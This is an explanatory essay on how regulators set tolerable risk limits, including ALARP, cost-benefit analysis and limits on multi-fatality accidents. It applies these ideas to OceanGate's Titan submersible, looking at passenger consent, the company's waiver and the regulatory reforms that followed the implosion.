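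Shipping has separate risk limits for crew and passengers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, writes some of its rules using a method called Formal Safety Assessment. Britain proposed the method in 1993 and the IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by IACS, the association of ship classification societies. The guidelines set the highest tolerable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for crew and 1 in 10,000 for passengers, and treat 1 in a million as negligible for both. Crew members are paid, trained and familiar with the ship, while most passengers have to trust that it is safe.

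### Turning a yearly limit into a limit per trip

If *L* is the yearly limit and a person makes *n* trips a year, the highest permitted risk per trip is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *L*)^(1/*n*)

For small risks, this is almost exactly *L*/*n*.

| Yearly limit | 1 trip a year | 20 trips a year | 500 trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (workers, crew) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (public, passengers) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 5 million |
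| 1 in a million (broadly acceptable) | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 500 million |

Airline travel is well within the limit. At the worldwide rate of one death per 13.7 million boardings, someone who flies 20 times a year has an annual risk of death of about 1.5 in a million. Even someone who flies 500 times a year would have a risk of only about 1 in 27,000.

For riskier craft, the conversion gives strange results. Suppose a craft makes 500 trips a year with the same pilot and a new passenger each time. The passenger's limit allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per trip, but the pilot's allows only 1 in 500,000, so the craft has to meet the stricter limit. If the operator instead hired 25 pilots to make 20 trips each, the pilots' limit would allow a risk of 1 in 20,000 per trip. The craft could then be 25 times as dangerous, and the operator should expect a pilot to be killed every 40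 years instead of every 1,000.

Annual limits give even odder results for once-in-a-lifetime trips, because they allow more risk per trip the less often people travel. If a regulator spreads the risk of such a trip over 50 years of adult life, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a risk of 1 in 200 on the one trip, and the workers' limit allows 1 in 20. At 1 in 200, a company that carried 1,000 such passengers a year would kill about five of them each year, even though each passenger's risk, averaged over the 50 years, would stay within the limit.

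A looser limit per trip for people who travel rarely is partly justified, because someone who takes a risk once is in less danger than someone who takes it every week. But a yearly limit applies to each person separately, so it doesn't restrict how many people an operator kills in total. People who pay for one rare adventure may also pay for others, each with its own full allowance. Counting the whole risk in the year of the trip is better than averaging it over several years, because it keeps the limit at 1 in 10,000. Even so, the limit for one trip is 500 times as loose as for a daily commuter. A limit per mission, like NASA's limits on loss of crew, avoids the problem because it does not depend on how often anyone flies.

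### As low as reasonably practicable

When a risk falls between the highest tolerable level and the broadly acceptable level, British operators have to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board, about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. An owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr.

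Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the judgment, which let the owner leave out a precaution only if its cost was in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a cost slightly above the benefit is not enough. The court also held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

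SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that Edwards was a civil claim for injury, decided 25 years before the Health and Safety at Work Act, which HSE enforces through criminal law. HSE relies on Edwards partly because, as it acknowledges, the courts have given little other guidance on what ALARP means.

In practice, the ALARP rule matters more than the numerical limits. *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), by Germany and IACS, quotes the IMO's guidelines as stating that most shipping risks fall in the middle region, where ALARP applies, but that nobody has yet verified this for every type of ship. ALARP can also expose an obvious omission without an exact estimate of the risk. Under it, OceanGate would have had to show that the price of the certified window it turned down was grossly disproportionate to the danger of a window failing at the depth of the Titanic.

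ALARP can justify almost any risk if reducing it is expensive enough, so HSE also sets a fixed upper limit on risk.

### What a smaller risk is worth

Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare money with danger. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* explains it with 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so one death is expected among them. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent that death. The value of a statistical life is then $9 million, which is the total these people would pay to remove a small risk to each of them, not the amount one person would accept in exchange for certain death.

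The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023 prices, and it raises this figure as prices and incomes grow. Such figures come mostly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. They therefore depend on the assumption that workers know the risks and could have taken a safer job, as does Starr's comparison of miners' wages.

Some safety decisions are easy at any plausible value of a life. American car safety standards, including seat belts and airbags, added about $950 to the price of a new car and saved roughly 20,000 lives a year, according to Money and Banking's *Making driving safe* (2015). The cost was about $750,000 per life saved.

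An escape system for a small spacecraft is a harder case. Suppose a company loses a six-seat craft on 1 flight in 1,000, killing everyone aboard. An escape system would cost $20 million and save all six people in half of those accidents.

| | 1,000 flights | 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 3 | 0.3 |
| Value at $13.2 million per life | $39.6 million | $4 million |
| Cost per life saved | $6.7 million | $67 million |
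| Cost per seat, per flight | $3,333 | $33,333 |

The system is worth twice its cost if the craft makes 1,000 flights, but only a fifth of its cost if the craft makes 100. Each passenger gets the same protection in both cases, since the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, which is worth $6,600 at the US figure. But with only 100 flights, too few passengers share the cost. People on rarely used craft therefore tend to get less protection under cost-benefit analysis, and these craft also have the shortest safety records.

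ALARP could change the decision about the 100-flight craft. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* multiplies the benefits by a disproportion factor before comparing them with the costs. The company could still leave out the escape system with a factor of 3, but would have to install it with a factor of 10. HSE's yearly limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, would be stricter than either calculation, because a passenger who flew once would face five times that risk even with the escape system.

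Whether a safety measure is worth its cost also depends on the money value placed on preventing a death. The IMO's guidelines long used $3 million as the most that a measure should cost for each death it prevents. Germany and IACS proposed raising this to $8.7 million, based on data from 2019, or to $4.35 million for a measure that prevents only deaths and no injuries. The escape system, at $6.7 million per life over 1,000 flights, would pass with the American figure but fail with the proposed $4.35 million.

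HSE's main objection to deciding by costs and benefits alone is that this sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. A large enough benefit could justify a risk that would almost certainly kill a particular person. The value of a statistical life is also unreliable for large risks, because it is based on small ones. A person who would pay $1,320 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not necessarily accept $1.32 million to take a 1 in 10 chance.

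### Accidents that kill many at once

Limits on individual risk do not depend on how many people die in the same accident. To control large accidents, regulators use a graph, often called an FN curve, that plots the frequency of accidents killing *N* or more people against *N*. Suppose an operator expects an accident that kills 2 people once in 100 years, one that kills 10 once in 1,000 years and one that kills 100 once in 10,000 years. The curve is then at 0.0111 accidents a year for two or more deaths, 0.0011 for ten or more and 0.0001 for a hundred. A regulator draws a limit line on the same graph and rejects any activity whose curve rises above it.

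HSE fixed one point on such a line. It regards a risk of 50 or more deaths in one accident at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived near several hazardous plants. HSE studied the danger, the operators made improvements and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. That political decision about one industrial area is a narrow basis for a general rule. HSE's earlier document had also given the Canvey risk as 1 in 5,000 for an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, so the later limit of 50 deaths must have involved some further judgement.

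HSE warns against using this limit for very different risks, and aviation shows why. In 1992 it cited a predicted 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an aircraft crash in the UK killing 500 or more people. Nobody proposed closing British airspace, even though that frequency is five times what HSE later called intolerable for 50 deaths at an industrial site.

The slope of the line depends on whether 100 deaths in one accident are judged worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. If an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer, HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths implies a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 deaths. Some regulators have required it to be a hundred times rarer, which would make the limit for 500 deaths 1 in 500,000 a year.

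The case for treating deaths in large and small accidents equally is that each victim loses just as much. A stricter rule for large accidents can also lead to more deaths. For example, 100 people might travel either in one large craft with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost with everyone aboard, or in 50 two-seaters with a 1 in 5,000 chance each. The two-seaters would kill twice as many people on average. But under a rule that counts the harm of an accident as the square of the number of deaths, the expected harm from the two-seaters would be 25 times lower.

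Most early deaths do not happen in collective disasters. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer discusses economists' complaint that officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking.

There are also good reasons to care how deaths are grouped. A single crash can overwhelm hospitals or kill much of a small community. Parents who fly separately almost eliminate the chance that their children lose both on the same day, but nearly double the chance that the children lose one. Their choice is reasonable even though the expected number of deaths stays the same. These effects depend on who is aboard and what happens afterwards, so a regulator would do better to count them separately than to give large crashes extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power.

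Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff similarly argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor measure of an accident's effect on society, because people also react to what the accident suggests about future danger. People would learn almost nothing new from a car crash that killed five. The Titan submersible accident also killed five, far too few to come near any limit of this kind, but it showed that a company could carry paying passengers to the Titanic in a hull that nobody outside the company had approved.

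### Options and the people who bear the risk

In their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and two colleagues questioned the search for a numerical limit on risk. They argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option has costs and benefits as well as some risk. A patient may reasonably choose an operation with a 1 in 50 chance of death if the disease is worse, and refuse the same operation if a pill would work as well. The operation's risk is the same in both cases, so no fixed limit could give the right answer to both.

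On this view, a sightseeing dive with a 1 in 10,000 risk is a bad choice if another operator offers the same dive at 1 in 100,000 for the same price. It may be a good choice if there is no alternative and the passenger badly wants to go. Comparing the risk with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would give the same answer in both cases.

Regulators can reply that they need limits because they cannot examine every option for every passenger. A fixed limit is quick to apply, and an operator cannot get around it by comparing its craft only with worse ones. ALARP also addresses much of the objection, since it requires an operator to consider what else it could do. The argument in *Acceptable Risk* is therefore a good reason not to treat a craft as safe just because it meets a limit, but a weaker reason to have no limits.

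The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up everyone's risks and benefits. If a company saves $20 million by leaving out an escape system and the crew bear an extra risk valued at $4 million, the total is a gain of $16 million, even though the crew who may die don't get the money. Hansson holds that everyone has a right, though not an absolute one, not to have others expose them to danger, and that a benefit to somebody else does not automatically override this right.

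The legal scholar Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, draws on the same idea, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly accept pain today for a gain tomorrow, but a choice that gives one person the pain and another the gain needs a different justification. Keating compares cost-benefit analysis with two other standards, one that requires enough precautions to reach a safe level and another that requires all feasible precautions.

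Hansson accepts that a strict right against risk would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and every airliner endangers the people beneath it. He would allow people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians accept the risk from drivers partly because they also drive, or at least depend on deliveries and ambulances.

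Economists also reply that, over many decisions, most people will sometimes gain and sometimes lose, so a society that always chooses the largest total benefit should leave nearly everyone better off. This is plausible for road safety, where almost everybody both creates risk and is exposed to it, but less so when the same people keep bearing the risk. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers those who live below it while people further away share the benefits. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but often they do not, and people who are killed cannot be compensated. A fixed upper limit on individual risk, like HSE's, gives the people most exposed some protection, but it does not make the distribution of risk and benefit fair.

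Hansson's objection is weaker when people weigh their own risk against their own benefit, as passengers do when they decide whether to travel. It applies fully to people on the ground and to rescuers, who get nothing from the trip. It also applies when an operator saves money by skipping a test, because the operator keeps the saving while the people aboard bear the risk. Passengers who know about the missing test can at least demand a lower fare or stay at home.

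## Whether passengers may be carried at a one-in-a-hundred risk

If 1 in 100 of the world's 38.7 million airline flights in 2025 had crashed, there would have been about 387,000 crashes, more than 1,000 a day. If no one had survived, about 50 million passengers would have died, not far below the roughly 60 million deaths each year from all causes. A 1% risk per flight is about 80,000 times the airlines' average fatality risk from 2021 to 2025.

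People have flown and dived at a risk of about 1 in 100 per trip, though nobody would run an airline at that risk. The Space Shuttle lost 1 flight in 68 and carried a schoolteacher, and OceanGate's experience with its first hull suggested a risk of roughly 1 in 100 per deep dive. Those craft made few trips, and the people aboard knew they were doing something dangerous.

### One dive, 10,000 micromorts

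A passenger who makes one trip has a 99% chance of surviving it. Someone who makes 20 such trips has an 18% chance of dying, and someone who makes 69 is slightly more likely to die than survive. A single trip carries ten times the risk of death that Britain's Health and Safety Executive tolerates for a worker in a year.

At 10,000 micromorts, the trip is about as dangerous as climbing Everest. A 2020 study by Raymond Huey and colleagues put the death rate there at about 1% of climbers. The best-known count of deaths from BASE jumping, or parachuting from a fixed object such as a cliff, is nine in 20,850 jumps at the Kjerag cliffs in Norway from 1995 to 2005. The United States Parachute Association counted nine deaths in about 3.9 million skydives in 2024.

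| Activity | Chance of death | Micromorts |
|---|---|---|
| Trip at a 1% risk | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Everest expedition | about 1 in 100 | about 10,000 |
| BASE jump at Kjerag | 1 in 2,317 | 432 |
| Skydive in the United States | about 1 in 430,000 | 2.3 |

One trip at a 1% risk is therefore as dangerous as 23 BASE jumps or about 4,300 skydives. The BASE figure is old and comes from a single site, so it may not describe the sport today. The Everest figure covers weeks on the mountain, while a dive to the Titanic takes most of a day.

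### The case against

The case against carrying passengers at this risk has four premises:

1. Passengers cannot inspect or control the craft.
2. A service repeats its trips, so it will probably kill somebody sooner or later.
3. A safer craft exists, or somebody could build one.
4. The trip does not give passengers enough in return for the danger.

Passengers had almost no control over Titan. Nobody aboard could leave until someone outside unbolted the front dome. Expertise helped little. Paul-Henri Nargeolet, who died on the last dive, had worked for years with the French submersible Nautile, but no amount of diving experience would have let him see a separation inside a carbon-fibre wall. A climber on Everest, by contrast, can watch the weather, notice that a guide is exhausted and turn back. Tandem skydivers have no more control than Titan's passengers, since they hang from an instructor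 who packed or chose the parachute, but their risk is only about 1 in 500,000 per jump.

A company that runs enough trips will probably have a fatal accident, even if each passenger is unlikely to die. At a 1% risk per trip, the chance of at least one fatal accident is 63% over 100 trips and 95% over 300. OceanGate originally wanted a hull that could make 10,000 dives, and at this risk that many dives would lead to about 100 fatal accidents. But this argument doesn't apply to a single expedition, and it doesn't explain why a passenger who wants to go only once should be stopped.

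Whether anyone could offer a safer trip depends on the destination. The two Russian Mir craft had already taken tourists to the Titanic. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *CG 115 Interview- Deep Sea Explorer*, an explorer who made about 50 dives in them recalls that an outside classification society kept them classed until they retired. A tourist in 2023 could not buy a Mir ticket instead because the craft had retired, but they had shown that a company could build a much safer craft for the same dive. Nobody has shown this for a Moon landing, and NASA accepts a 1-in-30 risk for its own astronauts.

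The last premise is the hardest to test because people value the same trip so differently. The price of a ticket gives some idea.

### What the risk costs on a $250,000 ticket

OceanGate first advertised a dive to the Titanic at $105,129, the inflation-adjusted price of a first-class suite on the ship's only voyage. By 2022 it charged $250,000, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation Into the Implosion*.

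The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.2 million, so a 1% risk of death is equivalent to a cost of $132,000. Adding the $250,000 fare brings the full cost of the dive to $382,000 per passenger. That is probably too low, because the department's figure is based on much smaller risks and on people of ordinary income. Someone with $250,000 to spend on a day trip would usually pay far more than average to avoid a 1% chance of death.

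The Coast Guard's account of the price rise contains a rough measure of the benefit. After a successful dive in 2021, one participant told OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the expedition had been worth $250,000. Most participants that year had paid the old price. If this one had too, the expedition was worth about $145,000 more than it cost, barely enough to offset a risk valued at $132,000. At the new price, nothing would have been left to offset any risk. The participant may already have allowed for the danger in the $250,000 figure, though perhaps by assuming a risk much smaller than 1%.

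The same method can show how much OceanGate should have spent on safety. Titan usually carried five people, so a 1% risk of losing everyone cost $660,000 per dive, while three paying passengers brought in $750,000. Cutting the risk to 1 in 1,000 would have been worth $594,000 per dive. A 2023 customs declaration cited by the NTSB valued Titan and its launch platform at about $4.2 million together. Over eight dives, the lower risk would have been worth more than that equipment, so OceanGate could have justified building a second hull and loading it in a tank until it broke.

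Some precautions cost almost nothing by comparison. In July 2022 the marine base in St. John's offered to cover Titan for the winter for $1,750, but OceanGate left it uncovered. With five people aboard, the cover would have been worth buying if it reduced the chance of losing the craft on a single dive by 1 in 38,000.

This weakens any defence of a 1% risk that appeals to what passengers are willing to pay. A passenger who reasonably thinks seeing the Titanic is worth great danger might not accept extra danger to save the operator $1,750.

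### Why some people would allow it

The best argument for allowing such trips is that adults can already legally take the same risk on Everest. Nepal sells permits for the climb, and companies sell places on guided expeditions. If a government allows paid, guided climbs that kill about 1% of climbers, it needs a better reason than dislike of submersibles or rich tourists to forbid dives that kill 1% of passengers.

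Climbing Everest differs from diving in a submersible in two relevant ways. Expeditions have recorded deaths on Everest for a century, so climbers can find out how dangerous it is. Much of the danger also comes from altitude, weather and ice, which no guide can remove, whereas the danger from a submersible's hull depends on how people designed, built and maintained it. These differences support requiring more from the submersible's operator, but they do not show that a 1% risk is always too high for someone who understands it. A government that accepted the climb could consistently accept a dive with the same risk if that risk were equally well understood and nobody knew how to reduce it.

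Exploration is a weaker reason to carry paying passengers, because people can explore without them. The explorer the U.S. Coast Guard interviewed had co-designed Deepsea Challenger, a one-seat submersible that reached the deepest part of the ocean in 2012. Its builders considered it experimental and never had the complete craft classed, but a classification society followed the design and testing of the steel sphere that held the pilot and approved it. The builders tested the sphere in a tank at its working pressure, then sent the craft to the bottom without a pilot. They planned to replace each window after 10 dives, though they thought it could last about 100. Only the two designers were meant to pilot the craft, and they intended to have a later two-seater fully classed.

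Passengers' money can still pay for exploration that would not otherwise happen. In principle, OceanGate's customers funded its research dives. But the U.S. Coast Guard found no significant scientific data from the 2022 expedition, and the water-sampling bottle was not ready for the last dive. By then the company was mainly selling trips to a wreck that other people had been visiting since the 1980s.

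Early aviation is a more serious precedent, since flying was once far more dangerous than it is now and became safe partly because people kept flying. But even the first generation of airlines was far safer per passenger than a 1% trip. In 1929, their worst year, US commercial airlines had 51 fatal crashes that killed 61 people. They carried about 173,000 passengers, so the risk was at most about 1 in 2,800, counting every victim as a passenger.

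Pilots took the larger risks. More than 30 died in the nine years when the US Post Office flew its own mail, and what airmail pilots learned about navigation and weather helped later passenger airlines. Aviation's history is therefore a good argument for letting test pilots and other informed crew accept high risks, but its numbers do not support carrying tourists at the same stage.

Supporters can also point out that few people would be exposed. If a company makes ten dives a year with three passengers each, a 1% risk of death per dive means about one passenger death every three years on average, fewer than on Everest in a typical season. This is a good answer to concerns about the total number of deaths, but each passenger still faces a 1% risk per dive, however many dives the company makes.

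### Stockton Rush's argument

Rush thought Titan was safe and never defended a 1% risk. In January 2018 he told colleagues that diving in it would be "one of the safest things I will ever do," and he piloted many of its dives, including the last.

Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, argued that submersibles were too safe. In 2019 he told Smithsonian magazine that regulations had made the commercial industry "obscenely safe" but had also kept it from innovating or growing. In 2022 he told the CBS correspondent David Pogue that "at some point, safety just is pure waste," since anyone who only wanted to be safe would never get out of bed or into a car.

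This is correct as economics. An industry with no deaths in decades might be spending money on precautions that save nobody, and at some point the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. But OceanGate was far from that point when it declined a $1,750 cover. The comparison with cars also fails at a 1% risk. A 15-kilometre car trip carries a risk of about 68 in a billion, so one dive at 1% is as dangerous as about 147,000 such trips, or two a day for 200 years.

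In a 2019 blog post explaining why Titan was not classed, OceanGate also argued that most marine accidents come from operators' mistakes rather than mechanical failure, and that classing a craft does little to ensure that its crew operate it well. It added that explaining every new idea to an outside body before testing it would slow innovation. The figures on mistakes come from an industry that inspects its hulls. If inspection prevents most mechanical failures, the remaining accidents will mostly come from human error, which is a reason to keep inspecting. OceanGate was right that classification can slow a new design, but the delay would have been worthwhile to find out how long the hull would last.

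Rush also suspected that established companies used safety arguments to keep newcomers out of a small market. He had reason to be wary, because some of his critics sold competing services. But they were right about the hull, and OceanGate could have tested their claim in a pressure tank.

The U.S. Coast Guard quotes a 2021 interview in which Rush said he hoped people would remember him as an innovator and added, "I've broken some rules to make this." Breaking a rule can be justified when the rule-breaker bears the consequences. Rush bore them, but so did four other people who had much less information than he had.

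### What US law requires of spaceflight companies

American spaceflight companies may carry passengers in craft that no government has certified as safe if the passengers give informed consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* describes this as the current arrangement between the industry and the FAA, which licenses the launches.

Before a spaceflight company takes a customer's money or agrees to fly them, federal regulations require it to describe in writing every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, in terms a layperson can follow. It must warn that there are also unknown hazards, and that the US government has not certified the craft as safe. It must also give the safety record of crewed spaceflight in general and of its own type of vehicle, including any accidents and what it did about them. The customer can then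 ask questions, and must sign and date a consent form that names the specific vehicle.

The rules do not require a company to estimate the probability of death or keep it below any limit. A craft with a 1% risk could lawfully carry passengers if the company made the required disclosures and met the FAA's other conditions, which mainly protect people on the ground. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* says that the agency checks that a craft works as intended and regulates its crew's qualifications. But with few exceptions, Congress does not let the agency regulate the safety of the people on board. It may, for example, act against a design feature or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so.

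Congress imposed this limit in 2004 as a "learning period," to give a young industry time to develop before regulators wrote rules for it. The limit was first due to expire in 2012. An earlier edition of a Congressional Research Service briefing lists extensions to 2015, 2023, January 2024 and March 2024, and others have followed. The limit now runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

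Passengers may not get new protection on that date. In 2023 the FAA indicated that it would need about five years to publish a final rule. If it takes that long after January 2028, the rule would come out in about 2033. Major industry groups opposed ending the learning period early because they wanted more shared experience and voluntary standards first. That position was reasonable in 2004, when private companies had flown hardly anyone. It is less convincing after more than twenty years, at least for suborbital craft, although a premature standard could still lock in a poor design.

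### OceanGate's waiver and "mission specialists"

OceanGate's waiver was similar to a spaceflight consent form. It mentioned death nine times, called the submersible experimental, and warned that no regulatory body had certified it. It also said that participants could decline to dive at any time. None of these statements gave the probability of death. A warning that passengers might die would also be true of an airline flight, which is about 80,000 times safer than a trip with a 1% risk of death.

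According to the waiver, the submersible had made fewer than 90 dives, 13 of them to the depth of the Titanic. More than half of the total were made with the hull that OceanGate had scrapped. A passenger who treated all 87 as safe dives in the same craft would have calculated an upper limit on the risk of 3.4% per dive. Counting only the 13 deep dives would have raised that limit to 20.6%.

The timing was also poor. Participants typically signed after they had paid and travelled to the port, and video shows the passengers on the last dive signing aboard the ship on the way to the wreck. By then they could not get a refund, because OceanGate gave none to anyone who withdrew within 180 days of an expedition. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the company chose this timing to pressure them. That may be too strong, because OceanGate's typical email in 2022 attached a draft and asked people to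 read it carefully. Nobody knows whether the passengers on the last dive received such an email. Spaceflight law avoids this doubt by requiring companies to disclose the risks before they take payment.

Leaving out bad news undermined customers' consent more than the timing did. When OceanGate cancelled its 2019 expedition, it told customers that the ship's operator had withdrawn over Canadian maritime law, but did not mention the large crack it had found in the submersible's hull. Some customers asked for refunds and others agreed to wait. Most of those who dived in 2021 had signed their contracts in 2018, so many had probably waited without knowing about the crack. A spaceflight company required to report its accidents and corrective actions could hardly have left such a failure out of its disclosures.

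OceanGate called its paying passengers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists," a term borrowed from the space industry. It had a reason to avoid calling them passengers, because a submersible that carries even one paying passenger in US service needs a Coast Guard inspection and certificate, while a research craft can avoid most of those rules. Coast Guard offices disagreed about whether OceanGate's older submersible Antipodes qualified as a research craft. The Miami office refused at first because customers were paying, then allowed only students in accredited oceanography programmes. OceanGate went back to the San Francisco office, where it had obtained a research designation before.

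Some participants did help, for example by bolting the dome shut, but many did little or no research. The written agreement required training and either a mariner's credential or an equivalent, and the company checked neither. Participants were legally passengers because they had paid for the trip. Calling tourists crew also matters ethically, because the International Maritime Organization tolerates ten times more risk for crew than for passengers, and the tourists face that higher risk without the training.

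### Consent when nobody knows the risk

OceanGate could not have told its passengers the risk, because it did not know how many dives the hull could survive.

People can consent to an unknown risk, as they do in medical trials. The first person to take a new drug cannot know the chance of serious harm, and neither can the researchers. That consent is meaningful because the researchers disclose what they know and what they don't, and an independent committee has already reviewed the trial. To be honest with its passengers, OceanGate would have had to tell them that the first hull had cracked, the scale models had failed at less than the depth of the Titanic, nobody knew how long this hull would last, and no outside engineer had approved it. Some people would still have gone, and their decision would have deserved respect if the company had also paid for an independent review.

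Not knowing the exact risk is also different from choosing not to find out. Researchers in a drug trial cannot learn the risk to people without giving the drug to someone, even after testing it on animals. OceanGate could have learned a great deal about its hull from a pressure tank. Trial and error is a good way to develop a hull only when nobody is inside it. *The Maritime Executive*'s "Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion" summarises the Canadian findings as describing a company that relied mainly on that method.

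Consent also has to be renewed when the risk changes. In the earlier example of a hull that may be damaged, a passenger who agrees to the first dive accepts a risk of about 1%. After the loud bang, the risk on the next dive is about 8%, so the operator has to tell the passenger about the bang and ask again. An operator who doesn't look at the data after a dive leaves its passengers to consent based on outdated information about the craft.

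A passenger's consent counts for little when the person asking for it contradicts the waiver, as Rush did. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, he told people that the acoustic monitoring would warn of a failure in advance, and he claimed large safety margins that nobody had confirmed. A passenger who read "experimental" in the waiver and then heard this from the pilot could easily take the waiver for a legal formality.

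### Crew, rescuers and families

Passengers can accept a risk for themselves but not for the crew. A pilot who made all 13 of the second hull's dives to the Titanic, at a 1% risk of death per dive, would have had a 12% chance of dying on one of them. Employees can consent to dangerous work, but not freely if they may lose their jobs for objecting. In 2022, after a contractor raised concerns about the navigation system and the loud bang, an OceanGate director told her that she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset." The company sent her home before her contract ended. At the least, an operator owes its crew the same information it has and the right to refuse a dive without punishment.

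Rescuers do not choose the trip. After Titan disappeared, 11 ships and four aircraft searched more than 12,000 square nautical miles. OceanGate had no remotely operated vehicle or second submersible on site and had not arranged for anyone to stand by with one. After losing contact, it let more than eight hours pass before its support ship called for help. The delay made no difference to the five people aboard, who had already died in the implosion. But the U.S. Coast Guard thinks that if Titan had been trapped on the seabed, its 96 hours of air would probably have run out before help arrived. The deepest successful rescue of a submersible was in 1973, at 480 metres, about an eighth of the depth of the Titanic.

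An operator that sends people beyond the reach of rescue should therefore bring its own rescue equipment or tell them plainly that nobody will be able to save them. It should also pay for any search, or insure against the cost, because otherwise taxpayers subsidize the trip.

Passengers' families can lose someone to a risk they never agreed to. OceanGate's last dive killed a father and his 19-year-old son. Giving relatives a veto would go too far, since they have none over climbing or motorcycling, but an operator could require life insurance for anyone with dependants. At a 1% risk of death, $5 million of cover would cost at least $50,000 for a single dive. The quote would also give passengers a risk estimate from an insurer that loses money if the estimate is too low.

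### What investigators want to change

The U.S. Coast Guard report recommends that submersibles carrying anyone other than their owner meet the standards of a recognised classification society. This would apply to any submersible in US waters and any that an American person or company builds, owns or operates. The report also recommends that submersibles no longer be allowed to use the research exemption that OceanGate relied on, and that they have voice communication at full depth. Operators would send a dive plan and an emergency plan to the Coast Guard before diving.

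The NTSB made four recommendations to the Coast Guard. According to gCaptain, the NTSB wants the Coast Guard to commission experts to study how people use submersibles and similar pressure vessels, share the results with the industry, and then write regulations based on them. That order makes sense because regulators would learn how existing craft operate before settling the details of the rules, but it will take longer than writing the rules right away.

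Better rules might not have stopped Titan. The Coast Guard concluded that the submersible was already breaking US law, because an American company owned it and it carried paying passengers without a certificate. Rush reportedly told an employee who raised this that he would register it in the Bahamas and dive in international waters. The Bahamas told OceanGate in 2019 that a submersible registered there had to be classed, and the company never contacted it again about registering Titan. Titan dived for three summers without being registered anywhere. A 2018 whistleblower complaint to the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, could have led the Coast Guard to intervene, but the two agencies failed to coordinate. OSHA now sends all such complaints to a Coast Guard inbox that duty staff monitor full time. This modest change might do as much good as a new design standard.

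Canada's transport department had an internal policy on passenger submersibles from 2005, but few officials knew of it and nobody applied it to Titan. When officials learned that Titan operated from a certified Canadian ship, they wrongly concluded that somebody was overseeing the submersible too.

In April 2026 Transport Canada published the bulletin *Requirements for passenger submersibles operating in Canadian waters*. Operators must report a dive 96 hours ahead, with details of the craft's certificates, depth rating and emergency plan. Inspectors may detain a foreign submersible that does not meet international guidelines or an equivalent standard. In the bulletin, the department also admits that Canada's ability to rescue people from a submersible is "extremely limited."

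The Transportation Safety Board of Canada welcomed the bulletin, but pointed out that such bulletins are guidance and cannot be enforced. Two months later it made six recommendations of its own. The most important for a craft like Titan would make the international guidelines compulsory for any crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, dives in Canadian waters or works with a Canadian support ship. The wreck of the Titanic lies outside Canadian waters, but the rule would have covered Titan's last dive because the support ship was Canadian. The Board also wants Canada to press for the guidelines to become binding worldwide, which would make it harder for an operator to avoid them by moving to another country.

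### Whether strict rules would stop new designs

Builders have a fair complaint about the existing American rules. The Coast Guard certifies passenger submersibles only to a depth of 150 feet (46 metres), because that is roughly as deep as rescue divers can reach. Industry leaders told investigators that this limit stifles new services and may encourage operators to ignore the law. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but OceanGate's history partly supports them. The company began with a classed submersible and asked about certifying it for passengers, then turned to the research exemption when it realised that the passenger rules would not let it dive deep enough. The Coast Guard's report recommends reviewing the limit and setting out a clear process for certifying new designs.

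Classification will probably make some new craft more expensive and keep others from being built. The builder of a carbon-fibre hull would have to pay for tests that the builder of a steel one could skip. That cost is justified because the tests provide knowledge about carbon fibre that already exists for steel. If a company can't afford the tests even at $250,000 a ticket, operating without them would put its passengers in greater danger.

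The Coast Guard's proposal does have a gap that could harm innovation. It exempts a craft that carries only its owner, so an inventor could dive alone in their own unclassed submersible, but a company could not put a trained test pilot in one. A better rule would resemble the US rule for amateur-built aircraft, which bars passengers but not test crew until the tests are complete. After uncrewed tests, builders could then run high-risk tests with pilots who understand the danger, but they would have to find out how long the hull lasts before selling seats.
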